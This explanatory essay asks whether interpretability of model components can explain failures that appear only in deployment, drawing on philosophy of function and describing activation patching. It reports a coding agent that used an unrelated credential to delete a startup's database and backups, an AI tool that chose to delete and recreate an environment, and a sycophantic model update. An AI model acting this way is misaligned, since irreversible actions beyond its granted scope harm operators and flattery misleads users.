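# Can interpretability of isolated model components explain failures that arise only in deployment?

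## Model components, deployment and the kinds of failure at issue

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts and what they compute. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. But companies run language models inside products and as *agents*, which are programs that work through a task over many steps and use the model's output to take actions such as editing files or running commands. Some serious failures have appeared only in that kind of use. It is an open question whether an account of a model's parts can explain them, and part of the disagreement is about what an explanation should provide.

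In April 2026 PocketOS, a software startup, lost its live database and the backups in nine seconds. Ticong (2026) relayed the account of its founder, Jer Crane, in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found an API token (a credential that lets software issue commands to a service) in an unrelated file and then deleted the storage volume that held the data. The deletion took a single web request, which Abdelwahab reproduced in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on the blog of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database.

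Something inside Claude turned the contents of the session into a deletion command, and in principle someone could trace which parts did it. Crane put more weight on the systems around the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's interface would wipe a volume without asking for confirmation, the backups sat on that same volume, and tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another. The news site Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis of what went wrong. The same model generated that diagnosis, which may not match the computation that produced the command.

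### How a transformer processes text

Claude and almost all other current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this process produces the whole output, whether it is a paragraph or a deletion command.

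The *weights* are the numbers adjusted during training. They normally stay fixed while the model runs, so the model uses the same weights for a researcher's ten-word test prompt and a customer's three-hour session. The *activations* are the numbers the model computes with those weights for each input.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the standard picture of what happens in between. For each token position the model carries a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back:

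h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and M(ℓ) is the output of its feed-forward layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Applying the formula layer by layer shows that the final stream is the original token representation plus everything that the heads and feed-forward layers added. People hope to explain a model piece by piece in large part because this sum has terms with known sources. But each term also depends on what earlier layers put into the stream, so the terms aren't independent even though they can be written separately.

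*Attention heads* move information between positions. At every position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream, called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, divides each result by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key, and converts the results into proportions that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in those proportions, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the residual stream. Attention is how a credential in a file thousands of tokens back can affect the token the model is generating now.

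*Feed-forward layers*, which many papers call MLPs, work on each position separately. They expand each position's vector into a larger space, apply a simple nonlinear function and compress it again. Researchers associate them with transforming information and recalling stored facts, though this division of labour between components is not strict.

### Components, features and circuits

A *component* is any part of a model that researchers can examine or alter separately, such as one attention head or one feed-forward layer. A *feature*, which also counts as a component, is a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable concept. A direction is a particular pattern across the thousands of numbers in an activation, and the more strongly the pattern is present, the more strongly the concept is. For Barez and colleagues, a pattern counts as a feature only if it predicts when the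 concept is present and if changing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They add that finding one such direction for, say, refusing a request doesn't establish that the model represents refusal only there.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The idea took its modern form in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image recognition. *Zoom In* makes three claims, which it labels speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models.

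The researchers' best example was a family of neurons in the image model InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. They could see in the weights that simpler curve detectors from an earlier layer excite a curve detector when their orientation matches at each point along the curve, and inhibit it when their orientation is opposite. They then set the weights by hand to implement this mechanism, and the resulting detectors largely mimicked the originals. This is a demanding test, and researchers have tested few later explanations of language models in any similar way.

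Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, "statements about model behavior could be broken down into statements about circuits". They acknowledged that a rigorous claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about the model's overall behavior. They also found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They called such neurons *polysemantic*, and noted that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single connection between them represents twenty-five relationships that cannot be considered individually.

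Five years later, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, still said the aim was to "decompose a neural network and study its parts in isolation". Their procedure is to break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. They also report that individual neurons and attention heads make poor units of analysis because both respond to several unrelated things. This problem pushed much of the field towards features. They consider a network understood when knowledge of its mechanisms can be used to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", which would include inputs from deployment, or to reach some other practical goal.

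Some circuit research looks for components that reproduce a capability across a whole set of test queries, and some traces how a model arrived at its output on a single query. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods explain how a model produces one specific token. But the Railway deletion request alone was dozens of tokens long, and it came in the middle of a working session.

### What deployment adds to a test

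*Deployment* means using a model for real tasks, inside whatever software delivers it. A typical test has a fixed list of inputs, one response to each, and a scoring rule.

Much of what deployment adds reaches the model as text. Users type things that no test author thought of. Sessions run long, so the model processes each new request along with a lot of earlier material. Tools return web pages, file contents and error messages, and other agents send messages. Operators add a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the user's words, which can have a large influence. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that one such prompt, for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The prompt changed the model's activations but not its weights, so a component that researchers have described on one set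 of inputs may contribute something different on another.

Deployment also adds things that never pass through the model as text. *Serving software* runs the model's arithmetic on particular hardware and selects each token from the scores, so a fault there can corrupt the output even when the weights are sound. Tools turn the model's text into actions, and permissions limit those actions. Aghzal and colleagues divide an agent into perception, memory, reasoning, actions, and a monitoring stage that compares outcomes with expectations, a loop in which the language model is central but only one part.

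A *deployment-only failure* is one that appears when a model is used in its real setting but did not appear in testing. Good test scores cannot rule out such failures. One reason, according to Barez and colleagues, is that two models can produce identical outputs on a test while computing them in very different ways, and a model that relies on a shortcut will do well until it receives inputs on which the shortcut fails.

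### Where the cause can lie

Some deployment failures come from a disposition the model already had before deployment. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and that a trial with a small number of users went well. Some expert testers had remarked that the model "felt" slightly off, but no pre-launch evaluation tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The tendency was therefore in the weights before launch. Testing may also have triggered it, because the trial involved real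 users, who probably liked some sycophantic answers. If so, the trial produced the behaviour but counted it as a success.

Other failures build up over a *trajectory*, the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions on a task, because each output becomes part of the next input. Aghzal and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites for up to ten interactions per task and gave it a list of the available actions at every page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. In one experiment, they scrambled the list with noise at steps where the model had originally chosen a valid action. At half of those steps, the agent had used the same value earlier in the task, and it recovered the value from its action history. Copying from the history helped in that experiment, but it could presumably also carry a mistake forward, and someone who examined only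 the final step would then see a model copying correctly from its context.

The cause can also lie outside the model, in the serving software, the tools or the permissions. A dispute over an outage at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 shows how hard this is to establish. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make certain changes, and the tool settled on a plan to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon has an obvious interest in this explanation, but its point about permissions is fair. An overly broad role explains why a destructive change could go through. It doesn't explain why the tool proposed that change, and Amazon did not dispute in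 its statement the report that it did.

### What makes the behaviour a failure

A separate question in all of these cases is whether the behaviour is a failure only because of what the setting requires. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming, and the complaint was about the habit across a whole product. The model's computation could be the same whether the word is charming or tiresome. The web agent's errors also depend on the setting. Trying to use a search box counts as an invented action on a page that has none, but the same output is correct on a page that has one. The deletion request in the Railway case would have been routine cleanup if it had targeted a disposable test volume.

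Explaining a failure involves three separate questions: what caused the output, what makes it a failure, and what change would prevent it. OpenAI could answer all three for the goblins. The cause was a reward signal for the Nerdy style, which favoured outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The tendency then spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt. The goblins were a failure because of how often and where they appeared. To prevent them, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added a line to the instructions in Codex, its coding tool, which suppresses the goblins but leaves whatever produces them in the weights.

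The investigation OpenAI describes compared outputs and reward scores and did not examine attention heads or features. It explains what caused the model to acquire the habit during training. Identifying a circuit would explain a different kind of cause, which is how the trained weights lead the model to mention a goblin in response to a given prompt.

A successful remedy is weak evidence about the cause of a failure. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the PocketOS data and changed its interface to delay every deletion by 48 hours. The delay would have saved the database whether an AI agent or an engineer sent the command. Remedies inside the model can be just as uninformative. Aghzal and colleagues corrected 85% of their agent's invented actions by shifting activations along a single direction, which also disrupted 7% of the valid actions, but they still describe their explanation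 of the failure as partial.

Component analysis most directly addresses what caused an output, and it sometimes suggests a change that would prevent it from happening again. Calling the output a failure also requires a standard, and theories of function disagree about whether anything inside the model can provide one.

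## What makes a model's behaviour a malfunction

A mechanic can take a water pump out of a car, test it on a bench and find it faulty. This is possible because the mechanic already knows that the part is a pump and how much water it should move. The parts of a trained language model don't come with this information. To call an attention head faulty, someone has to say what it should have done, and philosophers disagree about what determines that. Most of them were writing about things such as hearts and can openers, so their accounts need some adapting for language models.

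Suppose a coding agent has an attention head that copies the identifier of the most recently mentioned storage volume into the command the model is writing. During training, the volume mentioned last was nearly always the one the user meant. At one company, though, an automatic log keeps listing other volumes in the middle of sessions. The head copies an identifier from the log, and the agent deletes the wrong volume. Real heads rarely work in such a simple way, but even here it isn't obvious whether the head has malfunctioned.

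### The part's role in a larger system

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, attacked the assumption that stating a part's function explains why the part is there. For Cummins, the heart's pumping explains how the body can circulate blood, not why the heart is there. People often explain a system's complicated capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities of its parts and showing how the parts are organised. For example, an assembly line can turn out a product because each worker can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order.

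A part's function is then whatever ability such an explanation relies on. Put more exactly, the function of a part x in a system s is to do φ, relative to an analysis A of the system's capacity to do ψ, if two conditions hold:

1. x is capable of doing φ in s.
2. A adequately explains how s can do ψ, partly by citing x's capacity to do φ.

This makes a part's function depend on what someone is trying to explain. The heart also makes a noise, and calling it a noise-maker sounds odd only because people rarely use the noise to explain anything important. Cummins adds that an analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts' abilities are compared with the whole's, and the more the parts' organisation explains what the whole can do.

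Circuit research is functional analysis of nearly this kind. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers can understand a part's role only by working out what it contributes to wider behaviour, and that the best way to divide up a network depends on what they want to explain. In an analysis of the agent's ability to write commands, the copying head's function is to supply identifiers. But Cummins's definition doesn't favour the capacities people want a system to have, so someone could also analyse the agent's capacity to delete the wrong volume, and in that analysis the head is working very well.

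The definition also allows few failures to count as malfunctions. The first condition requires that the part be able to do its job, so a head that cannot copy identifiers doesn't have the function of copying them, and its failure to copy them isn't a malfunction. Cummins accepted that people do say a device has a function it cannot perform, but attributed this to the intentions of designers and users. The analysis sets those intentions aside, partly because a device's real function can differ from its intended one, which Cummins thought likely in complex computers, among other cases.

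A defender of the causal-role account can reply that "capable" is incomplete until someone specifies the conditions. A failing heart may be capable of pumping enough blood with medication but not without it. It can have the function of pumping because it pumps well enough under some conditions, and still be dysfunctional because it doesn't under normal ones. Similarly, the copying head can supply the right identifier when no log interrupts the session. This reply explains malfunction, but someone still has to decide which conditions are normal, and causal analysis can't settle that. If sessions full of logs are normal at this company, the head is dysfunctional there and healthy elsewhere, even though its weights are the same.

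### What training selected

A can opener that won't open cans is still a can opener, and Millikan uses this example against Cummins in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). She thinks he described what it is for something to function *as* a pump but left out what it is for pumping to be its purpose. On Cummins's definition, clouds arguably have the function of making rain because of their part in the water cycle, but they have no purpose.

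Millikan instead defines function by history. Roughly, an item has the *proper function* F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did F. An item can also inherit the function F from whatever produced it, if the producer has the function of bringing about F and normally does so by making such items. The definition covers organs, learned behaviours and artefacts. Millikan accepts the strange consequence that if a cosmic accident assembled a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, the double's heart would have no function, because it would have no history. Philosophers call accounts of this kind *selected-effects* accounts. Karen Neander, another of their main defenders, held that a biological part malfunctions when it cannot do what it was selected for.

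Training resembles selection imperfectly, since it repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the model's errors rather than breeding a population of rival attention heads. Still, the copying head keeps copying because copying reduced errors, which is roughly the kind of explanation Millikan's definition requires. Some philosophers, including Justin Garson, extend selection to processes within a single lifetime, in which some brain connections outlast others because of what they do. Duplicating the trained model fits Millikan's wording more closely, since a company copies a weights file partly because earlier copies did well in tests.

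On this account, an attention head malfunctions if it can no longer do what training selected it for. If a bad disk corrupts the weights on one server and the copying head there stops copying, that head malfunctions because it is a copy of a working head and can't do what the original did. Whether a head malfunctions doesn't depend on the deployment, because every copy has the same history.

But training can also select behaviour nobody wanted. If a reward signal produced ChatGPT's goblins, as OpenAI found, the parts of the model behind them are doing what training selected them to do, and on a selected-effects account nothing in the model has malfunctioned. The same would apply to flattery, to the extent that users' ratings rewarded it. Looking for a broken part may therefore not reveal such failures.

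Davies (2000) argues in *Malfunctions* that selected-effects accounts cannot make sense of malfunction. They define a functional category by past success, so its members are the items with the property that made their ancestors successful. A defective item lacks this property, so it doesn't belong to the category and the category's standard doesn't apply to it. A heart that cannot pump, for example, would be a lump of tissue that violates no norm. Davies concludes that the historical approach explains malfunction no better than its rivals do, although its defenders claim this as its advantage.

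One reply is that an item must have the successful property when it joins the category but needn't keep it. A heart that worked for sixty years and then failed would still count as a heart. This doesn't help with hearts that are malformed from birth, so another reply is that an item belongs if it descends from successful ancestors and its structure is close enough to theirs, even if it never worked. For example, some people are born with a hole between two chambers of the heart, but their hearts still develop in almost the usual way. "Close enough" is vague, but biological categories may be just as vague.

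The first reply carries over well to language models. It covers both the corrupted copy and a head that later training has damaged. The second carries over much less well, because separately trained models start from different random weights, and a head in one needn't correspond to the head in the same position in another. If a model never learned to copy identifiers, the model as a whole lacks that ability, and it would be odd to pick out one of its heads as a malformed copying head.

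### Typical performance and harm

In medicine, the argument is about what makes a condition a disorder. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, responds to Christopher Boorse, who defines a disorder as the failure of an internal mechanism to perform its biological function. Boorse treats this as a purely factual matter, defining a part's function as its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction within a reference class, such as people of the same sex and a similar age.

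A model neither survives nor reproduces in the relevant sense, so an interpretability researcher would have to pick some other goal, such as completing users' tasks. The reference class is a bigger problem, because the choice of class largely determines whether a component counts as abnormal. If the class consists of all copies of the same model, every copying head is exactly typical, including the one at the company with the logs, and a defect that all the copies share can never count as abnormal. A researcher could instead compare the head's performance in one session with its performance across many sessions. The head would then look abnormal at the company with the logs, but only if most of the sessions in the comparison came from elsewhere.

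On Wakefield's own account, a disorder requires that a mechanism has failed to do what natural selection designed it to do, and that the failure harms the person by the standards of their society. The failure is a fact about the mechanism, but whether it causes harm depends on the mechanism's surroundings. The corrupted copying head might do no harm if other heads make up for it, which researchers call *self-repair*. The model would then contain a dysfunction without having anything like a disorder. The goblins are the reverse case, an unwanted effect with no dysfunction as far as training is concerned. Fagerberg (2024), in *A Domino Theory of Disease*, agrees that some dysfunctions are clearly not pathological but thinks biology alone can distinguish them from the pathological ones.

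If Wakefield's analysis is roughly right for models too, a malfunction requires both dysfunction and harm. Examining components can establish at most the dysfunction, so someone also has to check whether the output caused harm.

### What designers and operators intend

What the makers wanted is the obvious standard for an artefact, but it doesn't cover the specific roles that a model's components learn in training. Cummins allowed that people can explain the pointer on a sundial by giving the maker's reason for putting it there. Engineers likewise include attention heads in a transformer to let information move between positions, but nobody included a head to copy volume identifiers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe neural networks as grown rather than built. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy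 for XAI*, observes that parts of a network take on specialised roles during training, often ones that programmers did not foresee.

These intentions are therefore mostly about the whole model. Its developer publishes a description of how it should behave, an operator writes a system prompt, and a user asks for something. Deleting the wrong volume goes against all of these. Nobody planned the copying head, so it doesn't go against anyone's intentions. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues set by hand are a rare exception, because one that ignored curves would have been faulty by its makers' own standard.

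Intentions also differ between deployments. Maarten Franssen, a philosopher of technology, defines a malfunctioning artefact in terms of people's reasons for or against using it. A malfunctioning drill, for example, has features that give anyone who wants to drill a reason not to use it. If one operator wants a cautious agent and another wants a fast one, the first may have reason to avoid a model that the second has reason to use, or vice versa.

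Millikan thinks it is pointless to argue over the one correct analysis of function, and that both the historical notion and Cummins's are useful. That seems right for language models as well. A researcher who says that a head "has the function of" copying identifiers has usually established a causal role. This doesn't establish what the head should do, so it doesn't follow that every wrong identifier is a fault in the head.

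### Dysfunction, misfunction and copied software

*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) distinguishes two things that people usually call malfunction. An artefact *dysfunctions* when it is less reliable or effective at its function than people can justifiably expect from something of its type. For example, a starter motor with missing teeth sometimes fails to start the car. An artefact *misfunctions* when it can do its job but also has an avoidable, unwanted side effect. One model of film camera, for instance, took good pictures but overheated and could burn the person holding it.

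Floridi and colleagues keep the second idea separate from the first by treating safety as a constraint on how a device performs its function. If the function of a camera were to take pictures without burning anyone, they argue, it would also have to exclude every other harm the camera could cause, and that list would never end. A coding agent has the same problem on a larger scale. Nobody could list everything it should avoid damaging while it does what the user asked.

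Whether an effect is avoidable depends on the alternatives. Petrol cars pollute, but in 2014 Floridi and colleagues did not count this as a misfunction because a comparable car that didn't pollute was hard to find. They expected the verdict to change as cleaner vehicles became widely available at similar cost, even though the petrol car itself would be no different.

They also point out that a misfunctioning whole often contains a dysfunctional part. If a water heater leaks carbon monoxide, for example, a seal has probably failed. But they describe a gas range that scorched the floor beneath it because the manufacturer had not installed an adequate heat shield. Every part of the range was sound, so testing the components one at a time would have revealed no fault. A model could fail in the same way if it has no mechanism that checks what a volume contains before deleting it. A search for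 a faulty head would then not find one, however good the tools were.

Floridi and colleagues argue that software cannot dysfunction. They distinguish a *type*, such as a particular program, from its *tokens*, the individual installed copies. A copy dysfunctions only if it does worse than other copies of its type. But all copies contain the same instructions, so one can do worse than the rest only if the hardware fails, and then the fault lies with the hardware. If a programmer means to write a program that multiplies x and y but writes one that adds them, every copy adds correctly, so none dysfunctions.

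Floridi and colleagues hold that the type cannot dysfunction either, because any fault at that level is a mistake in the design. The adding program does what its design specifies, so the mistake is the designer's. In 2008 an update to the online game EVE Online used the same file name as a file that Windows needed in order to boot, and several thousand computers would not start. Every copy of the update would have done the same thing, and Floridi and colleagues trace the fault to the engineers. They allow that a type can misfunction in a limited sense, when its copies produce a side effect that a comparable program with the same function would not.

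PocketOS presumably ran the same Claude weights as every other customer of that model, so it didn't have a bad copy. A fault in the weights is in every deployment, even if only one ever receives the input that triggers it, unless a deployment's copy differs because it has been corrupted, compressed or retrained.

The point about design applies less well to models. Someone wrote the instruction to add and made a mistake in doing so, but nobody wrote the copying head. If the trained weights count as the design, no output could violate it. If the design is instead what the developer wanted, the weights can depart from it without anyone having made an identifiable error.

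de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument even for ordinary software. They say that it assumes engineers have complete control over what a machine does and that a program is a self-contained unit. In practice, software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and tools have a hand in creating and running it. Its performance can therefore get worse without a hardware failure or a design error. In a summary on their website, Understanding Software (2025), they add that the questions of what failed and why generally have no single clear answer. Both assumptions look weaker still for a language model, which nobody programmed line by line and whose behaviour changes with the prompt and the tools around it.

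Misfunction is the better of the two categories for many deployment failures. When ChatGPT answered people's questions but also mentioned goblins, it was doing its job with an avoidable side effect. That side effect belonged to the model as a type, rather than to one running copy of it.

### Mismatch

Biologists use the term *mismatch* when a trait does what evolution selected it to do, but in an environment where the result is useless or harmful. For example, newly hatched goslings follow the first large moving thing they see, which in nature is nearly always their mother but in a well-known case was a scientist's boots. The copying head at the company with the logs looks like another case of mismatch. It copies the volume mentioned last, as it did in training, but that is the wrong thing to do with these logs.

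Whether a mismatch is also a malfunction depends on how we describe the function. The goslings' mechanism worked if its function is to follow the first large moving object, but failed if its function is to follow the mother. Similarly, the head's function could be to copy the volume mentioned last or to supply the volume the user means. Both descriptions fit the training data equally well, because the volume mentioned last was nearly always the one the user meant.

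Garson prefers the narrower description of a part's function, the effect closest to the part, because a diagnosis should tell a doctor where to intervene. If a broken rib stops someone breathing properly, the doctor should treat the rib, not the lungs. Garson also holds that a trait is dysfunctional only if its own make-up prevents it from working, so an unplugged toaster isn't broken. *Biological functions and dysfunctions* (2024) rejects both restrictions. It defines functions as dispositions that selection favoured and allows a trait to be dysfunctional because of its environment.

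The narrow description is more practical for interpretability because researchers can check whether a head copies the volume mentioned last without knowing what any user wanted. But under this description, a great many deployment failures involve no malfunctioning component. The broad description lets researchers say that the head failed, but they can't establish this by examining the head alone.

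Machine-learning researchers would more likely call this case *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model was developed on and those it receives later. The two ideas overlap, but distribution shift describes only the inputs, not what happens to the part. For example, sessions might become so much longer than those in training that the head no longer finds any identifier. That is also distribution shift, but the head now fails even at its narrow job, so the case is more like the unplugged toaster than the goslings. Harm can also occur without a shift in the inputs. If a company decides on Monday that agents must no longer delete anything without approval, but tells only its staff, the agent receives the same kinds of text as it did on Friday, and software that monitors inputs for unusual patterns would detect nothing.

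### The dispute over brain disorders

The best-developed version of this argument is in psychiatry, over whether mental disorders are disorders of the brain. Wakefield's analysis requires that something inside the person has failed. Denny Borsboom, Angélique Cramer and Annemarie Kalis argued against the view that mental disorders are brain disorders in *Brain disorders? Not really* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2019).

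They start from the theory that a mental disorder is a network of symptoms that cause one another. Sleeplessness might lead to fatigue, fatigue to poor concentration, and poor concentration to worry and more sleeplessness. If that is how depression works, no single condition in the brain produces all the symptoms, so neuroscientists will not find one. They also argue that the links between symptoms depend on what a person's thoughts are about, which a description of brain tissue leaves out, and on culture and surroundings. Compulsive gambling, for example, requires somewhere to gamble. They conclude that neither the biological nor the psychological level has priority in explaining a disorder.

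Some commentators doubted that this rules out explanations in terms of the brain. Every symptom and every link between symptoms still involves some process in the brain. A cause that is spread out is harder to find than a single lesion, but it's still a cause. Surroundings can affect these processes, but that doesn't show that the processes happen outside the brain.

Part of this dispute is empirical, and that part should be easier to settle for language models. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can measure everything inside a neural network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like. They can run the same weights with and without the logs, but a psychiatrist can't do the same with a patient. If one component accounts for a cluster of failures, researchers have a fair chance of finding it. But better measurement wouldn't settle whether a given pattern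 counts as a disorder in a patient or a failure in a model.

### Two identical copies

Suppose two companies run copies of the same model. Both copies receive the same text, down to the last token, and both write a command that deletes a volume called "staging-2". The first company lets agents delete such volumes freely. The second requires a person to approve every deletion, but this rule is in the staff handbook and never reaches the model. The argument against locating failure in a model's internals then runs as follows:

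1. The two copies have the same weights and, on this input, the same activations.
2. The output is a failure in the second deployment and not in the first.
3. If internals alone settled whether an output is a failure, two copies with the same internals would either both fail or both succeed.
4. So internals alone do not settle whether an output is a failure.

The reasoning is valid, and the example guarantees the first premise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a neural network's properties *supervene* on low-level facts about it, which means that the properties could not differ unless those facts did. This is plausible for what a network computes, but if the argument is right, whether the result is a failure does not supervene on those facts.

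Millikan's accidental double is a similar case, except that the difference lies in history rather than surroundings. Two identical hearts differ in function because only one has the right past. The two copies of the model share their past, so a selected-effects theorist has to give the same verdict on every head in both. The theorist can accept the conclusion about the output and add that no component malfunctioned in either copy. The second company's deployment failed, but arguably the fault lay with the people who never told the agent about the rule.

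Defenders of component analysis can accept the conclusion too. The deletion command had a cause inside the model, and the same trace through the heads explains it in both companies. If the second company wants to know why its agent wrote that command, the trace is the right kind of answer. The rule explains why the command was a failure, and finding that out didn't require interpretability research.

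They can also point out that the argument depends on the rule never reaching the model. Suppose the second company puts it in the system prompt. The inputs now differ, so the activations do too, and the first premise is false. If the second copy still deletes the volume without approval, researchers can look for a cause inside it. Perhaps no head carried the rule to the position where the model began the command. Or perhaps the information reached that position but had too little effect on the output. Calling either of these a fault still takes a standard, but here the same standard applies whichever company uses the model. Developers train models to follow operators' instructions and intend them to do so, so a model that ignores a clearly stated rule falls short on both the historical account and the intentions account.

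In many real cases, the input probably doesn't state the rule but contains a hint, such as a file suggesting that the volume holds customers' data. A careful engineer would check before doing something irreversible. If the model should have checked too, it made the same mistake at both companies, though the first had no rule for it to break. The second premise is then false if the behaviour is described as "deleted without checking", but true if it is described as "deleted without approval". Investigators can't tell from the weights which description is right. They can find out what text reached the model, and they should do this before looking for a faulty component, because a component can't mishandle information the model never received.

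## How a behaviour is traced to a component

Once investigators know what text reached the model, they can look for the parts that turned it into the output. Most tracing methods change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output. Recording activations isn't enough, because a component can hold information that nothing later in the model uses. The results can be hard to interpret even on the short, fixed prompts that most of this research uses.

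### Activation patching

Suppose someone wants to know how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. The version that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call *denoising* involves three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence above, and the researcher saves its activations.
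2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a similar sentence with a different answer. This could be the same sentence ending in "Mary gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved clean value. Everything later in the model recomputes from there.

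Researchers usually score each run by its *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token, so here the measure is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The normalised effect of the patch is:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run, the effect is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. Patching this component therefore restored three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. An effect of 0 means the patch made no difference, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Researchers repeat the patched run for each component to see which ones matter.

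A patch can get a high score simply by damaging the model. If the damage left both names with equal logits, the logit difference would be 0 and the formula would give 0.5, which looks like a substantial effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and suggest checking the logit for each name separately. They still prefer logit differences to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting probability.

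The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean one was necessary. If the model needs two heads together, patching one at a time reveals them only under noising, because corrupting either head breaks the behaviour but restoring just one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough by itself, only denoising reveals them, because the model can still rely on the other head when one is corrupted. A score of zero in one direction therefore doesn't rule a component out.

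Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that distinguish the two leaders, but it misses any that make the answer a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. Someone investigating a deletion command would also have to choose what to compare the session with. Comparing it with one that mentions a different volume could show how the volume's identifier got into the command. To find out why the agent deleted anything, they would need a similar session in which it deleted nothing.

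### From single components to a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model, which GPT-2 small uses for the Mary and John task. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and is tiny by current standards. On sentences generated from 15 templates, it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

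Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affected it directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They used *path patching*, which changes what a head sends to one chosen target rather than to everything after it. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer.

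The heads closest to the output, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it. The researchers tested the copying separately by calculating what each name mover would output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, reduce the name movers' attention to "John". Other heads detect that "John" has occurred before and pass on its position. The complete circuit has 26 heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

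The paper proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model. Let F(C) be the same average when the circuit C runs normally and every head outside it is fixed at its average activation (*mean ablation*).

- *Faithfulness* requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- *Completeness* requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. In other words, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should do similar damage.
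- *Minimality* requires every head v to matter in some setting. There must be a set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance noticeably.

Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference. Completeness was harder to establish because there are far too many sets of heads to check. The gaps were small for sets chosen at random and for whole groups of similar heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for bad sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference, so the circuit evidently leaves out something that the model can use.

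Faithfulness is the easiest of the three tests to pass. A simpler circuit had a gap of only 0.1, but random removals quickly showed that it was incomplete. It also left out some heads that push against the right answer, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that omitting such heads can make a partial circuit look complete. Even the 26-head circuit depends on parts it doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward layers running throughout, and the model could not do the task when they removed every feed-forward layer after the first.

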